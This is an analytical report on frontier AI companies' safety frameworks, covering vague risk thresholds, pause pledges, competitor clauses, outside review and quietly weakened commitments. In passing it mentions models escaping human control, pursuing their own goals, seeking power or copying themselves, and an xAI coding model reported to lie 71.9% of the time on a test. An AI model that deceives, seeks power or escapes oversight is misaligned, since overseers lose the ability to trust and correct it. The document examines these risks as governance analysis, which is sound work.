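OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, but doesn't specify an acceptable probability. Executives who accepted a 1 in 50 chance of such a disaster could claim to have met that standard, as could executives who accepted 1 in 10,000. xAI set a lower threshold for severity, at more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack, but also didn't specify an acceptable probability.

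Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the April update to the version that SaferAI scored, is circular about what counts as acceptable risk. If a model stays below every capability threshold, Google DeepMind deems its risk acceptable. If a model crosses a threshold for misuse, the company can release it after judging that safeguards have brought the risk to "an acceptable level". Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

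The capability thresholds are often vague too. Several companies use phrases like "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help is meaningful. None of the companies set a clear numerical standard for their safeguards, such as a limit on how often attempts to trick a model may succeed.

OpenAI did put a number on one threshold. One way to reach its "Critical" level for AI that improves itself is to advance a whole model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks per generation as an example. If the company kept that up for three months, it would build about three new generations before it met the condition. OpenAI also has an earlier trigger, "a superhuman research-scientist agent", which is much more open to interpretation. The numerical condition is easier to check, though it might be met too late to be useful.

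Companies scored lowest on the dangers they understand least. The median score was 6% for measures to show that a model won't escape human control, and most companies that addressed the subject described research they hoped to do. Nine of the twelve scored zero for finding kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified.

### Who decides to stop?

METR counted eight companies with conditions for halting development. SaferAI asked how clear and firm the conditions were, and gave nobody more than 50%.

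The two groups read some texts quite differently. METR found no conditions for halting development at xAI, while SaferAI gave xAI 50%. xAI had written that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". SaferAI's score looks generous by its own rules, because xAI says only that it "may" do this, and shutting down a running system is different from halting development of the next one. METR did find conditions for halting development at Google DeepMind, but SaferAI gave the company only 10%.

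OpenAI uses firmer language. If a model reaches Critical, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet the required standard. But someone still has to decide that the model has reached Critical. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject, and the leaders are responsible for "all final decisions, including accepting residual risks". A board committee oversees them, and the board can reverse their decisions. Only OpenAI and Naver scored highly for having a real check of this kind.

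Companies also put off decisions about safeguards. Google DeepMind writes that its specific safeguards "may be determined" when a model reaches a threshold. By then the company has paid to build the model and has a stronger commercial reason to decide that modest safeguards are enough.

Google DeepMind's April update improved its framework in some ways. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the changes, the company now tracks some risks earlier and has set a higher security standard for models that people could misuse, with protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or terrorist groups. But the company can also proceed if "we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate", so it could miss the new standard without breaking its framework.

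Even the word "will" can commit a company to very little. In its current policy, Anthropic says it will keep its practices in line with the safeguards it describes in its Risk Reports, "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". Anthropic could drop a safeguard and still keep this promise by reporting the change. The promise is therefore mostly a commitment to tell outsiders about changes, which is useful. Anthropic also says it should make a strong attempt to stop lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk.

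### Outside checks

Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for involving an internal auditor in AI risk. More companies mentioned outside auditors, though often only for computer security. Anthropic promises a yearly outside review, but it covers only "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published a risk assessment on time without considering whether the assessment was right.

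All twelve companies scored 0% on promising to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference or suppression. An evaluator who finds something alarming may therefore need the company's permission to publish it.

Anthropic has since improved on this. Outside reviewers of its Risk Reports must now protect confidential information but otherwise "will not be restricted in what they can publish", including criticism of how Anthropic treated the review. They can't have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

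However, Anthropic rarely has to commission such a review. It must do so if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. The trust can ask for a review at other times, but that review may be private. Otherwise, Anthropic says it will "work toward" public external review. This is still more than SaferAI found in any of the twelve texts.

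### Competitor clauses

Some companies' frameworks include a competitor clause, which lets their safeguards depend on what rivals do. Such a clause can weaken a framework even if the rest of the text is firm.

In the framework that SaferAI scored, Meta's threshold applied only if a model "would uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. If a rival's model already enabled the same scenario, Meta's model might not reach the threshold, however dangerous it was.

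Google DeepMind considers rivals when it decides whether a model is safe enough to release. If similarly capable models are already public with few safeguards, it reasons that "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It can also accept its security for a model's weights if that security matches what others use for similar models.

In the version that SaferAI scored, Anthropic said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival had passed a threshold without equivalent protection. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. Under its current policy, Anthropic can still argue that it adds little to a danger others have created, but it then has to publish what it knows about its competitors' abilities and safeguards and explain what it has done to encourage regulation. SaferAI also found a marginal-risk clause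 in OpenAI's framework.

A single company can make a decent case for such a clause. Suppose three companies sell equally capable models, and their filters stop 99%, 95% and 80% of attempts to get advice on weapons. A terrorist who knows this will use the third model. The first two companies could let their filters slip to 80% and add little to the danger, because the third company's filter already let through one attempt in five.

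The first two companies did little immediate harm by relaxing their filters, but they made the danger much harder to reduce. If the third company improves its filter to 99%, the terrorist can switch to either of the others. Those two would then both have to improve, and neither would make the public much safer by going first.

In practice, the company with the weakest filter may have no framework at all. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba had signed the Seoul pledge or published a framework when SaferAI did its study. The example also assumes that attackers know which model is weakest. If they don't, every weak filter gives them another chance, and a company that calls its own contribution small needs evidence for that claim.

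The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has pointed out that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals went ahead with weaker safeguards. Google DeepMind similarly argues that some safeguards protect society only if every relevant developer adopts them. This argument is most convincing for misuse, where an attacker can choose between models. It is less convincing for a model that might act against its developer's wishes, since a second such model adds to the risk. Google DeepMind's text partly reflects this difference. It lists other public models as a consideration when judging safeguards against misuse, but not when judging safeguards on models that could automate AI research. For the security of the weights, it allows the comparison in both cases.

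Comparisons with rivals can also raise standards. Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better than Anthropic's own and would cost about the same to copy, but doesn't promise to delay a model while it catches up.

### The case for flexible wording

AI companies have good reason to avoid some firm promises, because nobody knows what safeguards a model will need in two years. Anthropic used to list the controls future models would require but found this "overly rigid". It now asks what a developer would have to show about the risk, and leaves the choice of controls open.

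A framework can also be useful inside a company even when outsiders can't enforce it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky puts "forcing functions" first among the goals he had when he helped develop the idea. If a policy says that training a certain model is unsafe without certain protections, people at the company have a reason to build those protections urgently. For that purpose, whether engineers and managers take the policy seriously matters more than whether a regulator could prove a breach.

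Publishing a framework also helps companies learn from each other. OpenAI says that Meta's framework informed the five tests it uses to decide which risks to track, and that its own reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. This is decent evidence that frameworks do more than improve a company's image.

SaferAI accepts much of this. It calls its criteria aspirational and says low scores may be natural in such a young field. It also concludes that the current texts suit experimentation within companies better than accountability to outsiders. GovAI, discussing Anthropic's rewrite, prefers that a company be honest about its constraints rather than make commitments it won't follow in practice. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

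Uncertainty about the technology is a good reason for vague safeguards, but it doesn't explain vague governance commitments. A company can promise to let evaluators publish their findings without knowing what its next model can do. It could also promise not to release a model until an independent reviewer had accepted its safety case, which would be a demanding commitment even if it left the tests unspecified. Companies may have other reasons to refuse, such as legal liability or the risk of a slow or incompetent reviewer, but those are arguments about who should have control.

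The defence based on internal learning has also become harder to make since California and the EU began using frameworks to hold companies to account. Some companies have responded by writing separate documents for the law. Anthropic published one in December 2025, and OpenAI (2026) followed in May with a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says it includes practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". Separate documents give a company more room to experiment in its voluntary framework, but readers now need to check both to find out what it legally has to do.

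## Why did Anthropic drop its pledge to pause, and what did critics conclude?

Anthropic's pledge to pause lasted from September 2023 to 24 February 2026, and the company never had to stop work because of it. The removal made headlines, but Anthropic had already weakened the pledge in 2024 by widening its exception.

### How the exception grew

Under the first version of the policy, Anthropic had to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards, except in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example, quoted by GovAI, was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, in a case where AI would help to stop it. The exception would not have applied just because a rival company had a smaller safety team.

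In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this with its competitor clause, which let it lower its safeguards once any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic did not present this as a retreat. In *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, it said it was "maintaining our commitment" not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. The change log reprinted in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) lists eleven notable changes from that revision but omits the wider exception. Seven months after the revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with the same promise. Someone who read only the first page would have thought the pledge much firmer than someone who reached the exception.

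### What Anthropic removed and kept

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) split the company's old requirements into two groups. Anthropic kept some as plans that it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do. It turned the more demanding ones into recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
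|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready for a more dangerous model | Pause, unless a rival is about to cross the threshold unprotected | Delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all close rivals are demonstrably safe |
| Protections already in place against weapons misuse | Required | Kept, with a promise to maintain or improve them |
| Security against state-backed thieves | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended for the industry |
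| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Written case that the risks are acceptable | No threshold |

Anthropic also reversed the burden of proof. It used to need evidence that a rival was careless before it could continue. Now it can continue unless it has strong evidence that its close rivals are careful, or clear evidence that it has no close rivals. So if it builds a dangerous model, can't make it safe, and doesn't know how well a competitor protects a similar one, it no longer has to stop. This is probably the usual case, because companies know little about each other's unreleased models.

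GovAI noticed some smaller removals. Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and references to cyberattacks from the policy, without explaining why in the document. GovAI guesses that the company no longer expects these to cause a catastrophe on the scale it has in mind.

### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to publish more information. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on all its public models, along with any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Unlike a system card, which mostly describes one model, a Risk Report has to give an overall level of risk and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify it. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if rival models are just as dangerous.

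GovAI knows of no other leading developer that explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way, and considers the coverage of internal models a real improvement. But Anthropic writes the report and decides what to redact, and it doesn't have to stop if the report's conclusion is unfavorable.

Outside review becomes mandatory only at a threshold that GovAI calls "a very high bar". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives several reasons for this in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A reviewer would comment publicly on secret information, and Anthropic could hardly respond without revealing more of it. Qualified reviewers with no ties to Anthropic's staff are also scarce. Karnofsky concedes that review should ideally start earlier, and that it doesn't partly because the team ran short of time.

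The other new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Within six weeks Anthropic had met two of them by launching some "moonshot" security research and finishing an internal report on how keeping user data for longer or shorter periods might improve its safeguards. Both goals were easy to meet, and meeting them doesn't by itself make a model safer. Anthropic then replaced the research goal with more detailed goals for the individual projects.

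### The later versions

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it added that it could pause whenever it saw fit, which was already true and commits it to nothing. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more say over outside reviews.

In May, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Before, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help a moderately resourced team with expert support. Now it has to be able to replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom such a team would otherwise need to recruit. That level of capability is harder to reach, but Anthropic also lowered the scale of harm that counts, from far worse than COVID-19 to comparable with it.

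The threshold for automating AI research also became harder to reach. In April, Anthropic set it at double the rate of progress it would expect without much help from AI. If its combined measure of computing power and better algorithms would normally grow 9-fold in a year, doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, or 81-fold growth (9 × 9). By July, progress also had to be double the fastest rate the company had ever sustained without such help. If it had once sustained 12-fold annual growth for three generations of models, the new requirement would be 144-fold (12 × 12).

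Raising the threshold makes sense, because an unusually good year could otherwise look like an AI take-off. But crossing it also triggers compulsory outside review and the remaining promises to delay, so raising it postpones both.

The July version also changed who inside the company sees the full Risk Report. In February, Anthropic had promised to share it with all staff who had ordinary clearance. It now promises the full report to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted one to the rest. In return, it must disclose each redaction in the public version and try to justify it briefly.

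### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If it paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. It acknowledged that this situation had not arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also said in its announcement that it had expected to add safeguards when a model crossed a threshold and show the evidence to governments and other developers, who would then act too. But the evidence was ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, and it added stronger protections in May 2025. It then supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether the risk was high. The results were still unclear, partly because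 more powerful models had come out by the time the trial finished. A company that pauses on such unclear evidence will struggle to persuade others to join it.

The higher safety levels also looked unattainable. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years the company would build models that needed protection from state-backed hackers. He saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without stopping development, potentially for years, or slowing it almost as much. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which describes the highest level of security as "currently not possible".

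Karnofsky's other argument is about honesty inside the company. He thought that declaring a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic and would have done the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't believe the company made any unreasonable judgments, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

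Anthropic made one such call two weeks before the rewrite, when it concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do an entry-level researcher's job. It admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing its own goals. The company published a report on that danger anyway, which supports Karnofsky's claim of good faith. But outsiders had to take the company's word on a close question in which it had a large stake.

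The pressure Karnofsky describes is a good reason to change something, but not necessarily the pledge. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and removed the temptation to judge leniently by letting an independent body decide when a model had crossed a threshold. That would not have answered Karnofsky's objection that a unilateral pause was a bad idea, so the case for dropping the pledge depends mostly on whether he is right about that.

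He thinks that in the political climate of early 2026 a lone pause would have made Anthropic "look deluded and over-alarmist" and encouraged its rivals. GovAI is more hopeful and argues that a pause would have been a credible sign of danger that might have prompted others to act. Nobody has tried a lone pause, so there is little evidence either way. But the climate can change quickly, and seven months after the rewrite, Anthropic's chief executive was calling on the whole industry to slow down.

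Anthropic and Karnofsky also describe the race differently. Anthropic calls it a collective action problem, in which everyone would be safer if all companies held back but no company can safely do so alone. Karnofsky doesn't think better coordination should be a key goal of these policies, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat any pause as an opportunity. If he is right, Anthropic's remaining promise to match careful rivals will seldom apply. Karnofsky rates both the benefits and the downsides of such promises as "pretty low".

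A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected to treating caution as a fixed trait that some developers have and others lack. The commenter argued that caution depends on what a company does, so a careful company that speeds up to keep pace with a reckless one is no longer careful. Anthropic can reply that it would still do more safety research than the reckless company. That may be true, but the same argument would justify almost any release as long as a worse company existed.

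### What the critics said

Few critics wanted Anthropic to keep the pledge regardless of the consequences. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and became one of the most persistent critics, called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he argued that the company had gained from the promise and should answer for breaking it.

Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. He also pointed to an old exchange in which someone found the conditions for a pause unclear. Evan Hubinger, one of the policy's drafters, replied that they were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the document.

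Hubinger's defence is that he was talking about where the lines were, which the policy did state, and not about whether Anthropic might later move them. This is a fair reading of that one exchange. Habryka answered that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can simply change the commitment, and that an honest description would have called the document an internal policy, published for transparency, with no promises about the future.

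Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whose comments Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi, 2026), thought the rewritten policy was an improvement. But Thomas agreed that the first version, and what many employees said about it in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were. Thomas called this "pretty poor judgement" and accepted a share of the blame.

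Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, had asked whether Anthropic used the commitments to recruit people worried about safety. Thomas answered that they "definitely played some role", though a smaller one than talk of Anthropic not pushing the frontier of AI. Although this is one employee's impression, it is better evidence than the figures on staff moving between companies, because it concerns the framework itself and comes from someone with little to gain by admitting it. Karnofsky was surprised by how few critics could name a specific promise and a decision that someone had based on it.

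Thomas rejected Ó hÉigeartaigh's suggestion that the pledge had been used to argue against stronger laws. Thomas said the pledge was meant to show that if-then commitments worked, so that lawmakers would adopt them. That was also the published plan in 2023, but it failed, partly because precise thresholds were so hard to write in advance.

Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for admitting the change before it had to break the promise, which he thought much better than quietly rewriting the policy just before a release. He still concluded that the company had broken promises people relied on, and that from now on it had "only statements of intent". He saw the public anger as the pledge working as intended. No court enforces a voluntary promise, so the main penalty for breaking it is public anger and lost trust. Karnofsky had complained that people treated the policy as a "sacred cow", but a company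 needs people to object when it breaks a promise if it wants them to believe the next one.

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", as Gallagher recalls in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. They reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power would stop funding a company whose safety promises limited returns.

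They were right about the outcome, but "easily" is more doubtful, since Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025 and needed a year to get it. There is also no public evidence that investors demanded it. Karnofsky's account of commercial pressure inside the company fits their theory but doesn't prove it. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, concludes that the pledge failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, which is closer to Anthropic's own view.

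Gallagher is much harsher about the separate document that Anthropic published for California's law in December 2025. Gallagher says it sets out levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. If so, Anthropic had kept its strictest promises out of the document the state can enforce, and could drop the pledge two months later without changing that document.

### GovAI's verdict

GovAI's researchers disliked the rewrite at first but came to favor it after a closer look. They reasoned that Anthropic had three options if it could not build the required safeguards in time. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the pledge and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. Or it could drop the pledge openly, explain why, and offer something in return. They preferred the third option because they had never thought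 Anthropic was likely to pause.

Karnofsky also discusses the option of publishing the Roadmap and Risk Reports at once and leaving the pledge alone until the company needed the exception. To use the exception, the company would have had to admit publicly that the danger was real. He rejected this option partly because staff would have had to work from two incompatible plans, and partly because he expected the admission to alarm nobody. The first problem seems manageable for a company that already keeps separate documents for the law and for its voluntary policy. The second reason is a guess about how the public would react, and Anthropic gave up the chance to test it by dropping the pledge.

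GovAI also attached conditions to its approval. It wanted Anthropic to campaign harder for regulation, since by the company's own logic only regulation can solve the problem. It also listed promises that Anthropic could have made on its own, such as a minimum budget for the Roadmap's goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. Neither would slow Anthropic down much, so worry about rivals doesn't explain why it left them out.

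### Was the pledge made for show?

Anthropic could have protected its image by keeping the pledge and writing requirements loose enough to meet, since it had never fully defined its higher safety levels. Few outsiders would have noticed. Anthropic mentions this option and says it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Instead, it accepted headlines about abandoning its core safety promise, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the policy was only ever marketing.

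Anthropic's decision to keep its existing safeguards is less informative about its motives. By its account, it had put them in place without excessive burden, while the requirements it dropped might have stopped its business. A cynical company would have made the same choices, and so would a sincere one that thought the dropped requirements were impossible to meet. Karnofsky similarly argues that any company that made such a pledge just to look good would abandon it as soon as it clearly mattered.

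The dates are more awkward for Anthropic. According to Thomas, early discussion of something like the new policy was widely accessible to staff by January 2025, and Karnofsky, whose main job was the policy, started pushing for it a month later. Yet in May 2025 Anthropic published a new version of the existing policy that still opened with the old pledge. A company can reasonably keep a policy in force while debating a replacement, and the board approved the change only shortly before the announcement. But people deciding whether to join Anthropic that year, perhaps because of the pledge, couldn't see that discussion. GovAI, which is sympathetic to the change, also faults Anthropic for letting readers believe the pledge was binding.

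Mowshowitz has said he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at a significant cost to itself. The company's halt to general releases of new advanced models, which began in November 2026, might eventually count, but it was only weeks old in early December.

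## Are commitments weakened more quietly than they are announced?

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and explained its reasons at length. The press covered the change as a retreat, as in Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. A company making a quiet revision, by contrast, doesn't announce the weaker wording, list it among the changes or give a reason, so readers find out only if someone compares the old text with the new one.

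In 2025, xAI and Google DeepMind both happened to publish new versions of their safety frameworks while SaferAI's researchers were scoring them. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that both companies had weakened some commitments without a clear justification.

### xAI: from "would" to "may"

xAI (2025) published a draft framework in February 2025 for models it had not yet begun to develop, and planned to release an updated version within three months. According to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, it was the Midas Project that pointed out when the deadline passed in May. The finished framework from xAI (2025) is dated 20 August.

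| Subject | February draft | August version |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers who attack the safeguards | xAI "will" use them | No commitment to use them |
| Warning the police of an imminent catastrophe | "would immediately notify" | "may notify", if xAI decides it is warranted |
| Shutting down a dangerous system | "would temporarily fully shut down" | "may temporarily fully shut down" |
| Trusted users who can get dangerous answers | Vetted users, such as safety auditors | Large business customers added as an example |
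| Limits on test scores | 11 examples | 2 limits |

The 11 limits in the draft were placeholders, so xAI had not committed to any particular number, but it had indicated what it meant to measure. Four of the limits were for tests of whether a model valued gaining power or spreading copies of itself, and whether it would let people change its values. In August xAI dropped those tests and added one for flattery, with no limit on the score.

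Some of the changes were probably improvements. The draft gave as an example a limit of 65% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, on which the much older GPT-4 had scored 82.2%. The August version instead requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions about biology and chemistry, which is more relevant because it measures what a user could get out of the model. xAI also wrote that it had put in place the protection against theft that it had only planned in February. "Would" is also natural wording for a draft that doesn't apply yet.

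xAI dropped outside testing of its safeguards and stopped promising to call the police, and SaferAI found no list of changes or reasons for them. The missed deadline had made the news in May, but the new wording seems to have interested only specialists. One specialist's LessWrong post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, called the remaining thresholds "near-meaningless" and criticized xAI for not saying whether it had met the 1 in 20 limit.

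xAI has replaced the framework at least twice since then. xAI (2025) gave it a new name in December. xAI (2026) told readers in June to expect "significant changes" as its models become more capable.

### Google DeepMind: additions in the announcement, removals in the text

Google DeepMind released version 3.0 of its framework on 22 September 2025. In the company's announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) called it "our most comprehensive approach yet". They described a new threshold for models that could manipulate people's beliefs on a large scale. The company also extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research, where it had previously reviewed only external releases. Both changes are improvements. Flynn, King and Dragan don't mention any removals, though they say the company had "sharpened"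 its threshold definitions.

SaferAI's comparison of the texts gives a different impression.

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that speeds up AI research | Progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Cyberattacks | Two thresholds, with numbers | One threshold, without numbers |
| Who reviews safety decisions | Three named councils | "the appropriate governance function" |
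| Revising the safety case after release | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Rivals' weaker safeguards | Not a reason to release | Can count in favour of release |

"Sharpened" overstates the first change. If AI progress reached 2.2 times its 2020–2024 rate, it would pass the example in version 2.0. Under version 3.0, the company could choose a later baseline. If progress in those later years was already 1.6 times the 2020–2024 rate, the new rate would be only about 1.4 times the baseline (2.2 ÷ 1.6), and the company's staff could argue about whether that is "substantial".

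The last section of Google DeepMind's document, titled "Past Updates and Changes", gives the dates of the two earlier versions, with links, but lists no changes.

Journalists mostly repeated what the company announced. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) and SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025) both came out on the day of the announcement and led with the new risks. A reporter on a deadline was unlikely to notice that a technical document no longer mentioned three councils.

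Google DeepMind has been fairly quiet about an improvement too. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the stronger version of April 2026 was the only one without a press release, and the company instead added a short note to the old announcement. So saying little about a change isn't always an attempt to hide something.

### OpenAI: an incomplete list of changes

When OpenAI announced its revised Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it listed and explained the main changes, including its decision to stop tracking persuasion, such as mass disinformation, as a catastrophic risk. Fortune (2025) covered this the next day and quoted an anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI who thought it reasonable. The researcher argued that persuasion is hard to test before release, is a much vaguer danger than weapons, and could be dealt with through OpenAI's terms of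 service. Google DeepMind added its manipulation threshold five months later, though it called the threshold exploratory. The two companies can't both have drawn the line correctly, but both explained their decisions, so readers can compare their reasons.

Other changes were harder to find. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out on X that the list of changes didn't mention that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular purpose). SaferAI noticed that the new framework has no equivalent of the first one's "dedicated workstream" to look for new kinds of risk, which OpenAI had included because it thought its categories were "almost certainly not exhaustive".

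An incomplete list can be more misleading than no list, because a reader who sees a careful summary has less reason to check the full text.

### Anthropic: a footnote eight days before a launch

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote about which thieves its "level 3" security had to stop. The previous version promised protection against "most insider risk", except from highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. The new version excludes anyone who has, or can request, even temporary access to "systems that process model weights", and classes them all as "sophisticated" insiders. The main text still lists "internal employees" among the people the company protects against, so a reader who skips footnotes would see no change.

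Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied level 3 protections.

Anthropic's change to its level 3 policy only partly meets the definition of a quiet revision. Anthropic called the change "minor", but recorded it on its website with a marked-up copy of the policy and explained it in the policy's list of changes. It argued that the main danger at level 3 was large numbers of people getting help with weapons, which was more likely to happen through tricks that defeat a model's safeguards than through theft. It also thought that too few employees could steal the model to affect the risk much.

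An outside AI safety researcher who compared the versions the day after the launch doubted that. Nobody outside the company knew how many employees could get the relevant access. Criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't stop its own staff may also struggle to stop hackers. Someone might also steal the model for commercial reasons and let it spread to people who want weapons.

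The researcher also suspected that Anthropic's security had not met the old standard, because the company otherwise had little reason to lower it that week. This is possible, but Anthropic may have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too costly to keep. The company didn't publish enough for outsiders to tell which explanation is right.

On the day of the launch, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported on a different change, in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. In March, Anthropic had replaced its promise to define level 4 in advance with one to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic mentioned the new promise on its website but not the one it had dropped. Both appeared together only in the list of changes at the back of the policy.

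Lovely later updated the article to say that a document linked from the website did discuss the change. A journalist investigating this promise had overlooked the note, so most other readers were unlikely to find it. Anthropic's spokesperson denied that the company could change its policy at any time, saying that the board has to approve revisions after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Board approval is a check on management, but it doesn't help the public notice a change.

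### Pledges removed from websites

A company can remove a promise more quietly from an ordinary web page, which has no version number and often no list of changes. In March 2025 the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had taken down a page about its safety commitments to the Biden administration. After TechCrunch reported this, Anthropic said it still stood by the commitments and would add a section about them to its website.

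Google removed a more important pledge that February, on the same day Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its safety framework. Google's AI principles had listed uses the company would not pursue, including weapons and some kinds of surveillance, and it deleted that list. Reporters noticed within hours, probably because the pledge was famous and easy to understand.

### Who compares the versions

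The Midas Project runs the best-known tracker, a dashboard called Watchtower. According to Gallagher, it records changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them. Gallagher says the group has found a "consistent pattern" in which commitments give way when they conflict with releasing a model. This may be true, but the group looks for failures and campaigns about them, so its cases can't show how often companies strengthen their policies or follow them.

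METR is more neutral and revises its comparison of the frameworks when companies update them, most recently in December 2025. But it describes what the current policies have in common and doesn't judge each edit. Some of the closest comparisons of old and new versions come from individual readers. After Anthropic's 2024 revision, for example, the post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* set out old and new passages and noted that the first policy was meant to deal with both security and a model copying itself out of the company, while the second dealt only with security.

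This arrangement is fragile because it depends on a few people willing to read footnotes, and the researcher who caught Anthropic's insider change complained that such criticism takes a lot of time.

Comparing texts also can't reveal a change in how a company interprets its own words. xAI's August 2025 framework required a model to lie less than half the time on a particular test. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. The framework contains no such exception, so xAI had in effect revised the rule without changing its text.

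### The attention gap

Companies have been making and dropping climate promises for much longer, and researchers have counted the outcomes. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (*Nature Climate Change*, 2025), Jiang, Kim and Lu followed 1,041 companies that had set targets for cutting their emissions by 2020. Of these, 88 (9%) missed their targets, and another 320 (31%) had targets that disappeared from their reporting. Companies whose targets disappeared therefore outnumbered those known to have missed theirs by more than three to one.

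When the companies first announced their targets, their media coverage became more favourable and their environmental ratings rose. When companies missed their targets, Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in their share prices, media coverage or environmental ratings, or in the number of environmental proposals from shareholders.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for AI. The closest evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute, whose reviewers concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported this prominently, which suggests that the press will cover weakened promises once others find them. But the reviewers were grading nine companies and did not record each revision or whether the company had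 announced it. Several of them are also prominent critics of the industry.

The four main revisions of 2025 show how much disclosure varies.

| Revision | List of changes | Reasons | Who noticed the weakening |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April | Yes, but incomplete | Yes, for the listed changes | Fortune and a former employee |
| Anthropic, May | Yes | Yes | An outside researcher |
| xAI, August | None found | None found | SaferAI and critics on LessWrong |
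| Google DeepMind, September | Additions only | For the additions | SaferAI |

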